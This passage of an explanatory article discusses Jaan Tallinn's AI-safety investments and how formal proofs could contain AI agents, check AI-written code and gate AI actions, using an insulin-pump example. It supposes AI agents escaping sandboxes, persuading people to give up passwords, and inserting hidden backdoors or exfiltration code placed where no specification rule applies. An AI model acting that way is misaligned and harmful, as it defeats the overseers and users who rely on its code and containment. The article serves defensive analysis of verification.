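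His argument about displacing other money is a partial answer to the objection. If another investor would have put in the same amount, Tallinn's money did not make Anthropic grow faster. But then any benefit must come from what he did differently as an owner, and his influence seems to have been limited. He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board, though he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted. Tallinn told Äripäev that later funding rounds also shrank Metaplanet's share considerably. And backing from someone known for worrying about AI may help a lab recruit engineers who share his worries, which other investors' money could not do.

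ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* puts Tallinn's donations to AI safety at about $170 million, based on a list he has published. CzechCrunch reports about $150 million for a wider range of causes, including biological threats. His Anthropic stake could pay for a hundred times as much, but only after he can sell it, and by his own forecast there may not be much time. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if nobody stops AI from escaping human control, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI*. He wants a moratorium on further training of AI models.

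The objection about the race applies much less to Sequent, which isn't known to train large general-purpose models, but it still applies somewhat. A proof checker marks every attempt as right or wrong without human help, so it is very useful for training AI by trial and error. Metz describes AI systems learning to write better Lean code this way, and the reasoning skills they gain may carry over to other tasks. But a company with $2.2 million will hardly change the pace of that research.

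In 2020 Tallinn donated money to Faculty, an AI company, for research on making current AI systems less biased and easier to understand. Fortune (2020) reports his view that such techniques might also make it much safer to deploy something smarter than people. That reasoning may not apply to Sequent, because he was talking about understanding AI systems and Sequent proves facts about ordinary programs. How much those proofs could reduce AI risk depends on what Sequent proves.

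### Protecting software from AI attacks

The most direct use of proofs is to remove bugs from ordinary software before an AI system, or a person using one, can exploit them. Sequent's work for Curve is an example, and Cooper's argument that cheap proofs favour defenders also applies to this use.

To someone worried about human extinction, proofs would matter more for the software that AI companies use to contain their own systems than for preventing theft from a Curve pool. An AI agent typically runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks it can reach, but a bug in the sandbox could let the agent out. One of the proofs about the operating-system core seL4 shows that a program can't change another program's memory without permission. An agent could not break that rule, however clever it was, as long as the hardware worked as the proof assumes.

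But an agent may be able to cause harm without exploiting a bug. If engineers give it access to email for its work, it can send a harmful message without breaking the sandbox's rules. It might also persuade someone to give it a password. The proof covers what the software permits, and the people who run the software decide what to permit.

Proofs of code also don't protect against attacks on encryption standards themselves. If an AI system found a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind a standard, attackers could read a program's encrypted messages even if a valid proof showed that the program followed the standard exactly. In the same week as Tallinn's BBC interview, people in the AI industry and the US National Security Agency warned that AI could weaken the security of online banking, government data and critical infrastructure. The Brussels Times reports that they advised organisations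 to move to more advanced encryption, although the agency later said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

### Checking code that AI wrote

Proofs can also let people use a program without trusting the AI system that wrote it. This matters if the system makes subtle mistakes, and even more if it might insert a flaw on purpose.

Suppose an AI model added a secret exception to the withdrawal contract that lets one Ethereum address withdraw any amount. There are about 10^48 possible addresses, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. A careful reader might spot the exception in a short contract but could miss it among thousands of lines. The rule that a successful withdrawal of *a* requires *a* ≤ *b* applies to every user, including the secret address. This contract breaks the rule, so HOL4 could not accept a proof that the contract follows it.

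A cleverer saboteur would put the flaw where no rule applies. The secret address might be able to raise the fee on deposits to 100% and collect the money without breaking any rule about withdrawals. Other kinds of software could calculate the right answer and also send a copy of the customer's data to a stranger. To rule this out, the model has to include network traffic, and the specification has to state that the program sends nothing else. Metz points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. They are even less likely to anticipate everything a hostile programmer might try.

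Alan would also suit this use. AI labs could ask for such proofs about the programs that monitor their models or control access to them, since those programs have fairly clear rules. Proofs would be harder for code that trains a model, where a subtle change could make the model worse without breaking any rule that people know how to write down.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Nothing published suggests that Sequent is trying to prove AI systems themselves safe. The startup could be confused with a research organisation that works on the safety of superintelligent AI and briefly had the same name. In *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, Irving explains that his group launched as Sequent about a month after the startup did, and renamed itself Resolution two weeks later. He describes the startup as the work of a friend and former colleague.

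Proving a safety property of a modern AI model is a different problem from proving one about a contract. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. An engineer could prove that it multiplies them correctly, but the proof would be equally valid for a helpful model and a dangerous one, because the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted automatically. Tallinn calls this style of AI research "maximally opaque", in contrast to the expert systems of the 1980s, which were far easier to read.

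David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). One of them, Max Tegmark, founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. Another, Clark Barrett, later co-founded &Truth. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the outcomes that are unacceptable;
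- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to a programme based on the idea, with Dalrymple in charge.

An insulin pump makes a good small example. Insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar, and too much of it can kill. Let *g* be the current blood sugar and *u* the dose that an AI system proposes. In a very simple world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and food can only raise it. The safety specification is that blood sugar never falls below 4. A small program, often called a gatekeeper, lets the pump deliver a dose only if

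*g* − 3*u* ≥ 4.

When blood sugar is at 10, the gatekeeper allows at most 2 units, which would lower it to 4 in the worst case. If the level is at least 4 before a dose, it is at least 4 afterwards, so by induction it never falls below 4 as long as the world model is right. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chose the dose, so it holds even if the system is a huge network that nobody understands, or one that is trying to harm the patient.

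### Who decides what counts as harm?

A gatekeeper that blocked every dose would satisfy the pump's specification, even as the patient's blood sugar rose without limit. The specification also needs an upper limit on blood sugar, but nobody can guarantee one for a patient who may eat any amount of sugar. Doctors have to decide how much risk of high blood sugar to accept in order to avoid low blood sugar.

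Critics argue that this becomes hopeless for AI systems that do all kinds of work. People disagree about whether an advertisement, a layoff or a military operation is harmful, and even where they agree, they can't express the judgement as a formula. Kumar's research on systems that satisfy the letter of a rule is a reason to take this objection seriously, because a powerful system would have many ways to exploit a bad definition.

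Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that a safety specification needs only to exclude certain unacceptable outcomes, not capture everything people value. They add that engineers can begin with limited tasks where experts already agree on some of those outcomes. This is a good answer for an insulin pump or a power grid, but a specification like this for a general assistant would leave out most of the harm people worry about.

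### Can a model of the world be good enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises the separate objection that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that matter most involve physical and social systems too complicated to model in enough detail. In the pump example, each unit of insulin might lower the patient's blood sugar by 4 points after a run. The permitted dose of 2 units would then take the level from 10 to 2, and the patient could lose consciousness even though the proof is still correct.

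Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered such criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the approach don't claim a world model has to be perfect. Engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, with safety margins for what they don't know. A system can also compare what happens with what the model predicts and switch to a safe backup when the two differ.

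Both remedies have drawbacks. If the pump's designers assume that a unit might lower blood sugar by as much as 5 points, the runner is safe, but the largest permitted dose at a level of 10 falls from 2 units to 1.2. Other patients may then get too little insulin. A monitor that detects the level dropping too fast can stop the next dose, but it can't reverse the last one. Designers can accept these drawbacks when the physics is well understood and changes are slow. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to an AI system's output, or a safety margin that would cover their reactions.

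### Are the networks too large to analyse?

A gatekeeper removes the need to look inside the network only when a program can check each action by its effects. A program can compare an insulin dose with a limit, but it can't easily check the effects of a page of advice, because they depend on who reads it and what they do next. For AI systems whose effects are hard to check, a proof would have to cover the network itself.

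Researchers can do this for small networks. Barrett co-created Reluplex, a program that in 2017 proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Reluplex ruled out most of them without examining each one. Language models have far more units, and nobody can write "the answer is harmless" as a condition on a few numbers.

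A faster method is to calculate a range for each unit instead of exact values, but over many layers the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. In a toy network with an input *x* between 0 and 1, two units each pass on *x*, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. Calculating from the units' ranges alone gives an output between −1 and 1. If the next layer multiplies this by 10, the range becomes −10 to 10, although the true value is still 0.

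Understanding what the units do helps keep the ranges narrow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small networks, similar in design to language models, that were trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The better they understood a network's method, the shorter and more precise the proofs could be. Gross and Agrawal, two of the people best placed to prove things about networks, have since turned to code. They founded Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the no-crash proofs.

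Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also reply that, instead of analysing the network, people could ask it to write an ordinary program for the task, together with a proof, and then run only the program. This is much more realistic now that proofs are cheap, in 2026, than it was when Dalrymple and his colleagues published their proposal. But it works only for tasks that an ordinary program can do, and people use large networks mainly because they can't write such programs for many tasks.

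Making proofs easier to produce also helps with only one of the proposal's three parts. DeepMind's agents could model an Arm processor because its designers had documented what every instruction does. No such manual exists for human society, and nobody appears to have published a proof that a large general-purpose AI system is safe under any broad definition of harm. Even if researchers could build systems with such a guarantee, a company could still train a more powerful system without one unless governments prevented this, as Tallinn is asking them to do.
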